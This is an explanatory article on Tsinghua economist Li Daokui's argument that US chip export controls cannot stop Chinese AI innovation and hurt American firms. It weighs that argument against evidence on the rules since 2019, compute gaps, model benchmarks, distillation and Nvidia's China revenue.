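# Li Daokui on US chip export controls and AI competition between the United States and China

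## Who Li Daokui is and which controls he is talking about

Li Daokui, who writes in English as David Daokui Li, is an economist at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He comments in Chinese and English on the rivalry between China and the United States, including the American effort to keep China from getting advanced computer chips. The US government does this through export controls, which are rules that forbid the sale of certain goods, software or services to foreign buyers or require a license for it. The chips matter because companies need them in great numbers to build and run artificial intelligence (AI).

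Li argues that the controls harm the United States and that they cannot stop Chinese innovation and may even speed it up. He wants the two countries to cooperate instead, and in 2026 he called for worldwide collaboration on AI.

### Li's career and what it qualifies him to judge

Li took his first degree at Tsinghua University in 1985 and a doctorate in economics at Harvard in 1992, with a dissertation on ownership, corporate control and privatisation, according to *LI Daokui*, his official Tsinghua biography. One of his Harvard advisers was Eric Maskin, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2007, and the two now lead a learned society on government and economics. Li taught at the University of Michigan and in Hong Kong, and he has been a professor at Tsinghua since 2006. From 2014 to 2017 he was the founding dean of Tsinghua's Schwarzman College, which runs a master's programme for students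 from many countries. He wrote *China's World View* (2024) for foreign readers.

He also advised China's central bank, the People's Bank of China, from 2010 to 2012, and the Aspen Ideas Festival lists him as a former member of the bank's monetary policy committee. From 2008 to 2023 he belonged to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), a large national body that advises the leadership but does not pass laws. In 2019 he became the first chief economist of the New Development Bank, a lender founded by Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa.

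All this makes Li well placed to describe how Chinese officials and companies respond to outside pressure. He has also published research on why governments sell off state-owned firms, on banks that can count on a rescue, and on how World Trade Organization membership affected productivity. Each of these topics bears on what happens when a state pays an industry to do without foreign suppliers. But his fifteen years on an official advisory body mean that he is not a detached observer of Chinese policy.

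The research areas on Li's Tsinghua page are all in economics, not chip engineering or machine learning. His closest connection to computing is his first degree, in management information systems. His predictions of how soon Chinese factories will catch up with American chip designers therefore depend on other people's technical knowledge, and they need checking against what engineers have found.

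### What an AI chip does

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers. Developers train it by feeding it huge quantities of text or images and adjusting the numbers slightly after each batch to improve its output. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. AI chips suit this work because, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains, they perform many calculations at once, far more than a traditional processor does.

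A rough calculation shows why AI developers need many chips. In January 2025 US officials proposed to control certain models whose training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. The H100, an AI chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its full rated speed. One H100 would therefore need 10¹¹ seconds, or some 3,000 years, to train such a model. Ten thousand H100s would need about four months, and in practice longer, because the chips lose time waiting for one another's results. Developers of frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) therefore compete for computing power, the amount of calculation available to them. They need more once customers start to use the finished model.

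Only a few companies can make such chips, and the chips need a special fast memory that is also scarce. This limited supply gives governments leverage.

### Chips, machines and companies

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the controls. It restricts chips, chipmaking equipment and named organisations, and each kind of restriction works differently.

The controls on chips are based on performance, so a seller needs a licence to ship a chip to any buyer in China if it exceeds certain technical limits. Manufacturers can avoid this requirement by designing chips that fall just under the limits. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a Congressional Research Service report for members of Congress, traces how Nvidia did this. After the bureau restricted the H100 and the older A100 in October 2022, Nvidia made the H800 and A800 for China, cutting the speed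 of the connection between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. A year later the bureau rewrote the limits to cover these versions too, and Nvidia then made the H20, which has less raw computing power but plenty of fast memory, so it is better at running models than at training them.

Restrictions on chipmaking equipment cover the machines a Chinese factory would need to make its own advanced chips, above all lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The most important supplier of lithography machines is the Dutch company ASML, and Japanese firms make other essential tools, so Washington had to negotiate with the Dutch and Japanese governments to align their rules with its own. A factory that cannot buy the newest machines can still use older ones and try to get more out of them. American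 firms also still sell China a lot of equipment, worth $4.2 billion in 2024, down from $6.8 billion in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service. The equipment rules are probably the part of the controls that matters most for Li's argument. A ban on finished chips hurts Chinese developers immediately, but the equipment rules have more effect on how quickly China can replace those chips.

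The Entity List, finally, is a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The restriction depends on who the buyer is and can cover ordinary products, but it applies only to organisations on the list. In November 2020 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, sold its Honor business to a government-backed consortium. The bureau never listed Honor, which went back to licensing American technology.

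Two further points of law come up again and again. Under the foreign direct product rule, a factory outside the United States may need an American licence too, if it uses American software or equipment to make the goods; this is how Washington can stop a manufacturer in Taiwan from supplying a Chinese customer. And a licence requirement is not always a ban. Officials may review applications under a "presumption of denial", which some lawyers regard as effectively barring the export, or case by case, which leaves a real chance of approval. The difference can be large. The Congressional Research Service cites figures according to which the bureau licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021. Huawei was on the Entity List throughout those months, and SMIC from December 2020. (Those are the values that the licences allowed; actual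 shipments may have been lower.)

### From Huawei to the October 2022 rules

China began its drive for self-reliance, the effort to make at home the technology that foreign governments could cut off, before any of these measures. In 2014 the Chinese government published a plan to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030. Some of China's later progress may therefore be due to this earlier effort rather than to American pressure.

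The United States took its first big step on 16 May 2019, when the Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List. *Huawei Technologies Co Ltd and 68 Affiliates Added to BIS Entity List* (2019), by the law firm Thompson Hine, explains that sellers now needed a licence to supply these companies with any item covered by the department's export rules, with a presumption of denial. In 2020 the department extended the restriction to foreign factories that used American technology to make chips for Huawei.

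These measures were aimed at one company, but in October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to anywhere in China. To close gaps in these controls, the bureau tightened the performance limits in October 2023, and in December 2024 it restricted the fast memory that AI chips need and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing scheme for nearly the whole world that would have made it harder for Chinese companies to obtain computing power through third countries. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

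The Congressional Research Service describes the purpose of the controls as keeping the American lead and slowing China's development of competitive capabilities. That is a more modest aim than stopping Chinese innovation, which Li says the controls cannot do. Evidence that China is still advancing therefore counts against the idea that the controls can stop Chinese innovation, but leaves open whether they can keep the American lead and slow China's development.

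### Tightening and loosening, 2025 to 2026

In March 2025, when Li was also commenting publicly on the controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security added 80 organisations to the Entity List (*Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities*, 2025). More than 50 of them were in China, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. Six were subsidiaries of Inspur, a large cloud computing company that had been on the list since 2023. Another was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which protested that it was a private, non-profit research institution. In its formal notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) accused two of the newly listed organisations of developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes.

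The next month Nvidia disclosed that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China, which halted sales of a chip it had designed to comply with the earlier rules. In July the bureau dropped a new restriction on chip design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms. By August it had also approved the H20 and a comparable chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. Former US officials complained that the administration was bargaining with national security decisions. The Chinese government was by then raising its own security objections to the H20.

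On 8 December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, then its second-best AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains the arrangement. The chips are made in Taiwan and must pass through the United States for testing before they can go to China, and the US government collects a 25% import tariff when they arrive there for testing. The detour may exist largely to allow the tariff, because American law forbids officials to charge a fee in connection with an export licence.

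In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security changed its licensing policy to consider exports of the H200 and similar chips to China case by case, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The applicant has to show that the sale will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers, and that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers. In late February, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, as reported in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

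### The remote-access rule and the bills before Congress

All the chip restrictions so far concerned where the hardware went. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still legally rent them by the hour in a data centre in Malaysia or Thailand until November 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*). The US government said its rule on remote access was meant to close this route (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*).

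The new rule took effect on 19 November. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China. The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, a score that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800, and the limit is equivalent to about 760 of them. That is far fewer than a company needs to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several sites, because linked data centres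 count as one.

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The bureau also began to require licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it feared buyers there would pass them on to China. It exempted certain customers with American headquarters. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and asked for talks.

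Enforcement remains a weak point of the controls. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the rules.

Congress may soon write stricter limits into law. In July members moved to attach three measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing objected at once, as Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, recounts. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed them for the first time on the day of Huang's hearing, according to the Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*,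 describes what they contain:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment by ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and would give allied governments 150 days to adjust their own rules. The companies would need American permission to service restricted machines already in China.

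None of the three was law as of 4 December 2026. Faisal adds that Nvidia had by then stopped selling even the H200s it had licences for.

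## Why Li says the controls cannot stop Chinese technology

Li gave his reasons at a discussion hosted by the China Public Diplomacy Association in Beijing on 27 March 2025, two days after the Commerce Department added 80 organisations to the Entity List. A reporter from the state-run newspaper Global Times asked him how the American restrictions were affecting China. The newspaper published his answer in *US crackdown measures might actually push China’s tech sector forward* (2025).

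Li had reason to be confident at the time. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* describes how DeepSeek's R1 model, released on 20 January, made many people rethink how far ahead the United States was. A week later, DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken OpenAI's ChatGPT.

### The argument of March 2025

Li's reasoning runs in three steps:

1. Scientists everywhere want to publish their discoveries, so basic research is open to every country and nobody can block it.
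2. Turning that research into usable technology depends on how many engineers and scientists work on it, and China has a vast number of them.
3. When the United States cuts off a product, Chinese engineers can therefore build their own.

Li concluded that the controls cannot stop Chinese innovation. He said they "might actually push China's tech forward" in some fields and "might slow us down a bit" in others, but he did not name the fields. His one example was the foreign software and technological tools that many Chinese scientists used to rely on. The United States cut off access to them "a few years ago", and Li said that building an alternative "was hardly a challenge".

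In Li's account of self-reliance, Chinese scientists used ready-made foreign tools for as long as they could get them and built their own only when they had to.

### The warning of 2020

Li had sounded more worried in late 2020, shortly after Joe Biden won the presidency. Speaking at Renmin University in Beijing, he ranked American restrictions "precisely targeted" at certain Chinese industries as the top risk to China's economy in the coming year. Wang also reports, in *Joe Biden could be biggest risk to Chinese economy next year*, that Li expected these restrictions because of what he had concluded from Barack Obama's new memoir: that Democrats feared China was eroding American advantages and had discussed restricting Chinese technology to keep the United States ahead.

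The two statements are compatible on innovation. A sudden loss of supplies can stop production within months, long before engineers can finish a substitute, so a restriction can seriously threaten the next year's economy without holding back technology over a decade. The statements are harder to reconcile on economic growth, because in 2025 Li also predicted that the restrictions would not slow it. He may have changed his mind after seeing Chinese companies cope with the 2022 controls.

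In 2020, Li described Washington's aim more accurately, as preserving American superiority. By 2025, he was arguing against the idea that the controls could stop Chinese innovation altogether, which is much easier to refute.

### What each claim would need

Li's remarks, and the wider debate about them, mix claims of very different strength:

- The controls fail to stop Chinese technology. A steady run of new Chinese chips and models is enough to show this.
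- The controls slow China less than Washington intended. To show this, one needs an estimate of the delay and also a figure for the delay that officials hoped for. "Keeping the American lead" is not such a figure.
- The controls leave China further ahead than it would have been without them. This requires a comparison with a China that nobody can observe, one that went on buying freely from Nvidia and ASML. Researchers can only approximate it, for instance by comparing growth before and after the controls.

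Ding (2023) warned in *Measuring China's Technological Self-Reliance Drive* that assessments of Chinese self-reliance will be fruitless without clear metrics, partly because the line between domestic and foreign companies is blurring. For example, a chip that Huawei designs and a Taiwanese factory makes could count as domestic or foreign.

The claim that the controls fail to stop China is easy to defend. By May 2025 it was also a common view outside China. *Deepseek* (2025), from the British defence think tank RUSI, holds that the controls had "only delayed, not stopped" innovation in the Chinese AI supply chain. But the controls were meant to cause delay, so anyone who calls them a failure has to argue that the delay was too short.

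### Is the knowledge still open?

The first step of Li's argument fits the early history of today's AI well. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind current language models, in 2017, and developers everywhere built on it. The leading companies have since grown more secretive. OpenAI left the model's size, the hardware and the training method out of its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing competition as one reason. Researchers at these companies may be as keen to publish as Li supposes, but their employers decide what gets published.

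Chinese companies have been more open. DeepSeek has released the weights of its V4-Pro model, the numbers the model learned in training (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). This helps other Chinese developers, but Americans can use the weights as well.

Developers can also learn from a secretive company by questioning its model. In distillation, they train a model on the answers of a more capable one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. Reuters found Chinese organisations using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to make up for the shortage of chips.

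Distillation supports Li up to a point, because it lets others acquire knowledge that its owners never published. But OpenAI and Anthropic have built safeguards against it, and these have already slowed Chinese developers, according to the unnamed insiders in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Li was talking about published science when he said that no one could block the flow of knowledge, and he is right about that, but a developer also needs a lot of unpublished knowledge to reach the frontier.

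### From software to chips

Li's example, software, is about the easiest case for his argument. A programmer can test a change in minutes and copy the finished program for almost nothing, so a country with a great many programmers can replace foreign software quickly. A chip factory puts each silicon wafer through hundreds of steps over weeks or months, and its engineers find out only at the end how many of the chips work. The factory also depends on machines that very few companies can build. If ASML may not sell its best lithography machines to China, engineers there have to develop their own version before Chinese factories can use one. Having more engineers helps with that too, but much more slowly.

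The Chinese government seems to see the difference. According to *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, the government gives its heaviest support to the chip industry and leaves domestic software frameworks largely to the big technology companies. But some software is also hard to replace. In July 2025, Washington dropped its restriction on chip design software as part of the deal over rare earth magnets. The restriction would hardly have mattered to Beijing if Chinese engineers could easily have built substitutes.

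Twenty months after Li spoke, Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms expert, told Tao that the most advanced lithography machines were the remaining bottleneck. Tao's article appeared in Global Times, which had also printed Li's argument.

Chinese industry has made progress in the meantime. Tao lists a domestic supplier of etching and deposition tools and reports that the chipmaker SMIC could process about 1.12 million wafers a month at the end of September 2026, counted in eight-inch equivalents, up about 10% from 1.02 million a year earlier. That figure covers all of SMIC's products, including older chips, so it is weak evidence of progress in AI chips. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute offers better support for Li's view, saying that processors from Huawei and its Chinese competitor Cambricon can already do many inference tasks, which means running a finished model.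 Chen did not extend this claim to training new frontier models.

Li's point about engineers is strongest where they can reduce the amount of hardware needed. In November 2026 the Beijing company Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The company says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion. Programmers have also adapted DeepSeek's V4-Pro to run on several arrangements of Huawei chips. A large supply of programmers helps most with this kind of work, which does not require a lithography machine.

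### A 3% gap and a sixfold gap

By October 2026 the best Chinese models appeared to have almost caught up with the best American ones. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3%, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Li's university, put it at two to three months, compared with two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough.

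The 3% comes from LiveBench, a set of questions and tasks for comparing models. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, gives scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. The 2.3-point difference is 2.8% of the higher score. But scores near the top of a scale are bound to look close, and the gap is larger when measured by points missed. Out of 100 points, DeepSeek's model missed 18.9 and Anthropic's missed 16.6, so DeepSeek's missed about 14% more. Only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese. Robert Lea, the analyst behind the figure, cautioned that such rankings keep changing.

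The gap in computing power is far larger. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a paper by the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates that in 2027 the United States will have about six times as much computing power as Chinese firms can use, including what they rent abroad. If Washington strictly enforced its limits on renting, stopped smuggling and withdrew permission to sell the H200, the United States would have twelve times as much.

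To see what these ratios could mean, suppose that an American and a Chinese developer each control the same share of their side's total computing power, and that the American company trains a new model in two months. The Chinese company would need a year with a sixth of the American company's computing power, and two years with a twelfth. If its engineers found a method that needs only a quarter of the arithmetic, those times would fall to three months and six months. Better engineering can therefore make up for most of a hardware gap, but only until the American company adopts the same method, which may not take long if basic research is as open as Li believes.

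A shortage of computing power also limits how many customers a developer can serve once a model is trained. Moonshot AI, another leading Chinese developer, drew attention in July 2026 with Kimi K3, a model that came close to the leading American systems. Shen (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that the company then had to stop taking new subscribers because demand exceeded its computing power. Chinese models still compete for users despite the shortage. In early October, V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models.

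### The slowdown of late 2026

Forecasts have worsened for Chinese developers since November. At the end of that month, CNBC reported Tao's view that scarcer Nvidia chips and measures against distillation could widen the gap between the best Chinese and American models through 2027. Xiang said that the gap "could persist for quite some time", but expected China to do well at making AI cheap and widely available. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap at up to nine months. The technology commentator Michael Parekh describes the American lead as growing from between three and six months to nine (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*).

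In November, Tencent announced that its next model would be late, and Alibaba announced that its cloud business would grow more slowly until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but people familiar with the company told reporters that the interval could stretch to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

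If that happened, "slow us down a bit" would understate the effect on frontier models. But the export controls are only partly responsible for the delays. Z.AI had planned to release a larger model, GLM-5.5, in November, and one of The Business Times' sources blamed the delay partly on safeguards against distillation, which private companies created. The same source expected the new limits on renting chips to push the launch into 2027. Those limits had been in force for a week when the article appeared, so their effect on Chinese models was still a forecast.

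The delays do show how much the Chinese companies still relied on American technology. DeepSeek had used Nvidia's H800 for its language model. Moonshot faces allegations that it built Kimi K3 by extracting capabilities from American models and using Nvidia hardware that the controls cover (Yu, 2026, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*). Li's third step is that the controls fail because Chinese engineers build substitutes. If the allegations are true, K3 is poor evidence for that step, because Moonshot got round the controls instead. Washington could reduce evasion by enforcing its rules better, but it can do little about a good Chinese substitute.

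### What China would have done without the controls

Li suggests that the controls push Chinese technology forward. One objection is that China was already trying to build its own chip industry. Its plan for a world-leading industry dates from 2014, five years before the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, and Caixin Global (2025) traces the turn towards self-reliance back to 1999. On this view, Chinese chipmakers would have advanced without the controls, and Washington's critics are crediting the controls with progress that came from Beijing's funding.

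But that money produced poor results at first. China missed its chip goals for 2020 and was only about 20% self-sufficient in chips at the end of 2022, according to the Institute of Geoeconomics' *China determined not to be slowed by U.S. chip controls*. Around a fifth of the main state fund had gone into real estate. One reason for the poor results was a lack of willing customers. Chinese companies that compete worldwide prefer the best chips whatever their origin, as American Affairs explains, and a subsidy to a chipmaker does not oblige a phone company to buy its products. Even Wei Shaojun, a leading adviser to the Chinese chip industry, complained in late 2020 that enthusiasm for making everything in China was "getting too hot".

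The controls gave these private companies a reason to buy Chinese products, which the state had failed to do. This is the best reply to the objection, and it fits Li's account of scientists who built their own tools only after losing the foreign ones. The same thing may be happening with AI chips. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Tao that companies that had planned to run their models on the H200 must now revise those plans, and that a long halt in shipments could speed up the move to domestic processors. Huawei, the first big target of the restrictions, has become central to Chinese AI, according to a New York Times report that Parekh cites.

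Revenue figures seem to support the reply, but they don't show whether the controls caused the growth. Caixin Global reports that revenue grew by 156% for Chinese chip designers and 144% for chip manufacturers between 2018 and 2024, or about 17% and 16% a year. Crediting the controls would require knowing how fast these companies were growing before 2018 and how much of the later growth came from state money, which Michigan Public (2025) puts at more than $200 billion. Revenue also rises when a factory sells more simple chips for cars and washing machines. The Institute of Geoeconomics lists difficulty in obtaining technology among the reasons China missed its goals, so restrictions on equipment may have held the industry back even as restrictions on chips brought it customers.

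Economists call the mechanism behind Li's suggestion infant-industry protection. A ban on selling foreign chips to China helps Huawei much as a Chinese import ban would, by removing foreign competition while Huawei learns. Beijing has also tried to wean its companies off American chips, as Rhodium Group points out, which makes it even harder to tell whose policy is responsible. Yet in the same talk, Li warned that American carmakers that rely on tariffs for protection will lose the drive to innovate. He could answer that Chinese chip companies still compete fiercely with one another, but he would then have to explain why domestic competition would not also keep American carmakers innovating.

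Like Li, Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that tighter controls would speed up Chinese self-reliance, though his company has a commercial interest in selling chips. Emily Harding of CSIS, in EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026), counters that some policymakers feel misled by the promise that selling chips would hold back China's own industry, because Chinese companies obtained the leading technology and copied it. If Harding is right, China would have learned from American chips with or without the controls.

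Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 allow a rough test. They show how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms, depending on American policy and how fast Chinese factories increase their output of AI chips.

| American policy | Chinese chip output grows slowly | Chinese chip output grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms rent computing power from American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
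| Strict controls, well enforced | 17 times | 5 times |

In both columns, strict controls leave China further behind. Li's suggestion could still be right if the controls cause the fast growth. The choice would then be between renting with slow growth and strict controls with fast growth, and the ratio is 5 in both cases. Even on this assumption, which is the most favorable to Li, the controls would leave China no better supplied with computing power in 2030 than a more permissive policy would. China would own more of the factories, but any advantage from them would come later.

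## Why Li says the controls hurt the United States

Li also thinks the controls make American companies lose customers. At the Beijing discussion in March 2025, he said that some US policymakers had introduced "terrible policies" that were "choking off the user base" of America's own technology in fields such as chips and AI, Global Times reported. In his view, these officials did not understand how technology develops or what America's interests are.

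He did not explain how the loss of users would damage the United States. Several American writers have made that argument in more detail.

### From lost users to lost leadership

ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, published perhaps the fullest version of this argument in spring 2025. A chip company has to pay for a new design before it can sell the chips, and it does so with earnings from the previous design. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* argues that the American market alone is too small to support this, so a company that loses its Chinese sales has less to reinvest. The economist Christine McDaniel had made the same connection in *U.S. Trade and Investment Restrictions* (2023), when China accounted for about 20% of Nvidia's revenue, 20 to 30% of Intel's and 60% of Qualcomm's.

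The Chinese customers still need chips, so they turn to Chinese suppliers, who can then spend the money on developing better products. ITIF's example is Huawei's Ascend 910, which a Taiwanese factory made until American restrictions forced Huawei to move production to mainland China. The move took two years and produced a chip only slightly better than the original, but analysts expected the next versions to match Nvidia's H100 at 60 to 70% of the cost. Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, has since said he is grateful for the American pressure and credited it with the company's new chip architecture, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei chairman thanks the US for export restrictions on chips*, though he has an obvious interest in telling Washington that its policy backfired.

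Huawei could then win customers in other countries. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) points out that Huawei already sells large numbers of phones and other devices in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, which gives companies there a reason to choose Huawei for their data centres. But Huawei can win these customers only if its chips are about as good as American ones.

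Li himself mentioned only the loss of users. His remark that the controls might push Chinese technology forward is the closest he came to the other points. ITIF also supports some of the controls. It wants to keep the restrictions on advanced chipmaking equipment, arguing that it is easier to control "the fishing rod than the fish".

### Nvidia's sales in China

Nvidia's revenue from China can be used to test Li's claim, but sources give different figures. For the year to January 2025, Quartz gives about $17 billion, or 13% of revenue, while edgar.tools' *Segment Information* gives $25 billion, or 19%. The figures differ because Nvidia later switched from counting revenue by where it shipped its products to counting it by where its direct customers have their headquarters, as The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) explains. The newer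 method suits Li's claim better because a Chinese company that runs Nvidia chips in Malaysia still uses American technology.

| Period | Revenue from customers based in China | Total revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| Year to January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| Year to January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |
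| Six months to July 2026 | $12.4 billion | $177.8 billion | 7% |

Li was speaking two months after the end of a year in which Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers had doubled. His best evidence at the time was probably Jensen Huang's remark, made the month before, that China sales were half of what they had been before the controls (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Nvidia says America's trade war with China is hurting revenue*). Huang presumably meant China's share of Nvidia's total sales.

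The sharp drop in Nvidia's Chinese revenue came after Li's talk. In April 2025 Washington began to require a licence for the H20, and Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers fell from $9.7 billion in the quarter that ended that month to $4.0 billion in the next. The company also took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for H20 stock and supplies it no longer had buyers for. In *出口企业失去市场,进口企业成本飙升,高关税全面冲击美国半导体行业*, Ni cites a New York Times report that Nvidia had been on course to sell more than $16 billion worth of H20s in China that year.

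So Li was right that Nvidia would lose Chinese customers because of the controls. But Nvidia has not cut its research spending. It spent about $12.9 billion on research and development in the year to January 2025 and $18.6 billion the following year, when its revenue from China fell by a fifth. As a share of revenue, this spending fell from 9.9% to 8.6%, according to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. If Nvidia had earned a further $16 billion in China and spent the same 8.6% of it on research, its research spending would have been about $1.4 billion, or 7%, higher.

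Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. It expects about $130 billion in the next quarter. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes that this forecast includes no sales of data-centre processors to China.

Yet customers based in China spent $7.9 billion with Nvidia in the quarter to July 2026, almost double what they spent in the same quarter of 2025. Nvidia cautions that the end customer and the shipping address may be outside China. A Chinese server maker can sell its machines anywhere, and some of the money may have gone on gaming chips or on equipment for data centres abroad. Smuggling also keeps some users on American chips. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that their data show more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each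 chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, that is 750,000 to a million chips.

### The toolmakers' losses

American makers of chipmaking equipment have more to lose. China accounted for 42% of world spending on such equipment in 2024. According to a Chinese broker's figures quoted by Ni, China provided 37% of Applied Materials' sales and 42% of Lam Research's. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, called American toolmakers "the biggest losers" from the controls because some of the restrictions did not apply to their foreign competitors, who were gaining market share in China (Export Compliance Daily's *American Toolmakers Viewed as 'Biggest Losers' in US-China Chip War* (2024)).

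The MATCH Act now before Congress would put ASML and Tokyo Electron under similar limits. That would make the competition fairer without restoring American companies' sales in China. The controls ITIF most wants to keep apply to the companies that depend most on China, which is awkward for its position. ITIF admits the cost and hopes that allied countries will buy more.

### Beijing's part in it

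In September 2025 China's internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and other large firms to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia made only for China, and to cancel existing orders. Quartz, which cites the Financial Times for the order, also reports that Huang was "disappointed". Two months earlier the Trump administration had reversed its ban on the H20, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said the aim was to keep China "addicted" to American technology.

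The China analyst Bill Bishop thought Beijing might have issued the order to press Washington to approve better chips, or to break with American technology sooner. He said in Semafor's *China bans Nvidia's AI chips* (2025) that if Beijing rejected the better chips too, people should stop believing the addiction theory. Washington then approved the H200 for ten Chinese companies, but Nvidia had sold them none by mid-May 2026 because Beijing objected, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). Sales of the H20 after the reversal came to about $60 million.

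Brookings blames this partly on Washington. Chinese officials had watched the United States allow the H20, forbid it and allow it again, and they did not want their AI industry to depend on a supplier that could be cut off at any time. This supports Li, but Brookings also argues that Beijing wants world-class chips of its own and will put up with somewhat weaker AI models for a few years to get them. If so, Beijing might have shut Nvidia out eventually whatever Washington did.

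The order of events supports Li's argument. Beijing had been planning a world-leading chip industry since 2014, yet it still let Chinese companies spend $25 billion with Nvidia in the year before the H20 restriction. But Beijing may have been waiting until Huawei's chips were good enough. Brookings says Chinese AI companies would still welcome more American chips. By late 2025, then, both governments were keeping Nvidia from selling to willing customers.

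### The case for accepting the losses

Supporters of the controls mostly accept that they reduce sales. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the controls as half of a strategy to restrict China's computing power while the United States builds up its own. On that view, the controls succeed if the gap widens. In testimony in June 2026, David Feith of the Hudson Institute cited an estimate that put American output for the year at the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips, at least 43 times Huawei's 62,000 to 160,000. On these figures, the fear that Huawei will win over the rest of the world also looks premature, since a company that cannot meet demand in China has few chips to export.

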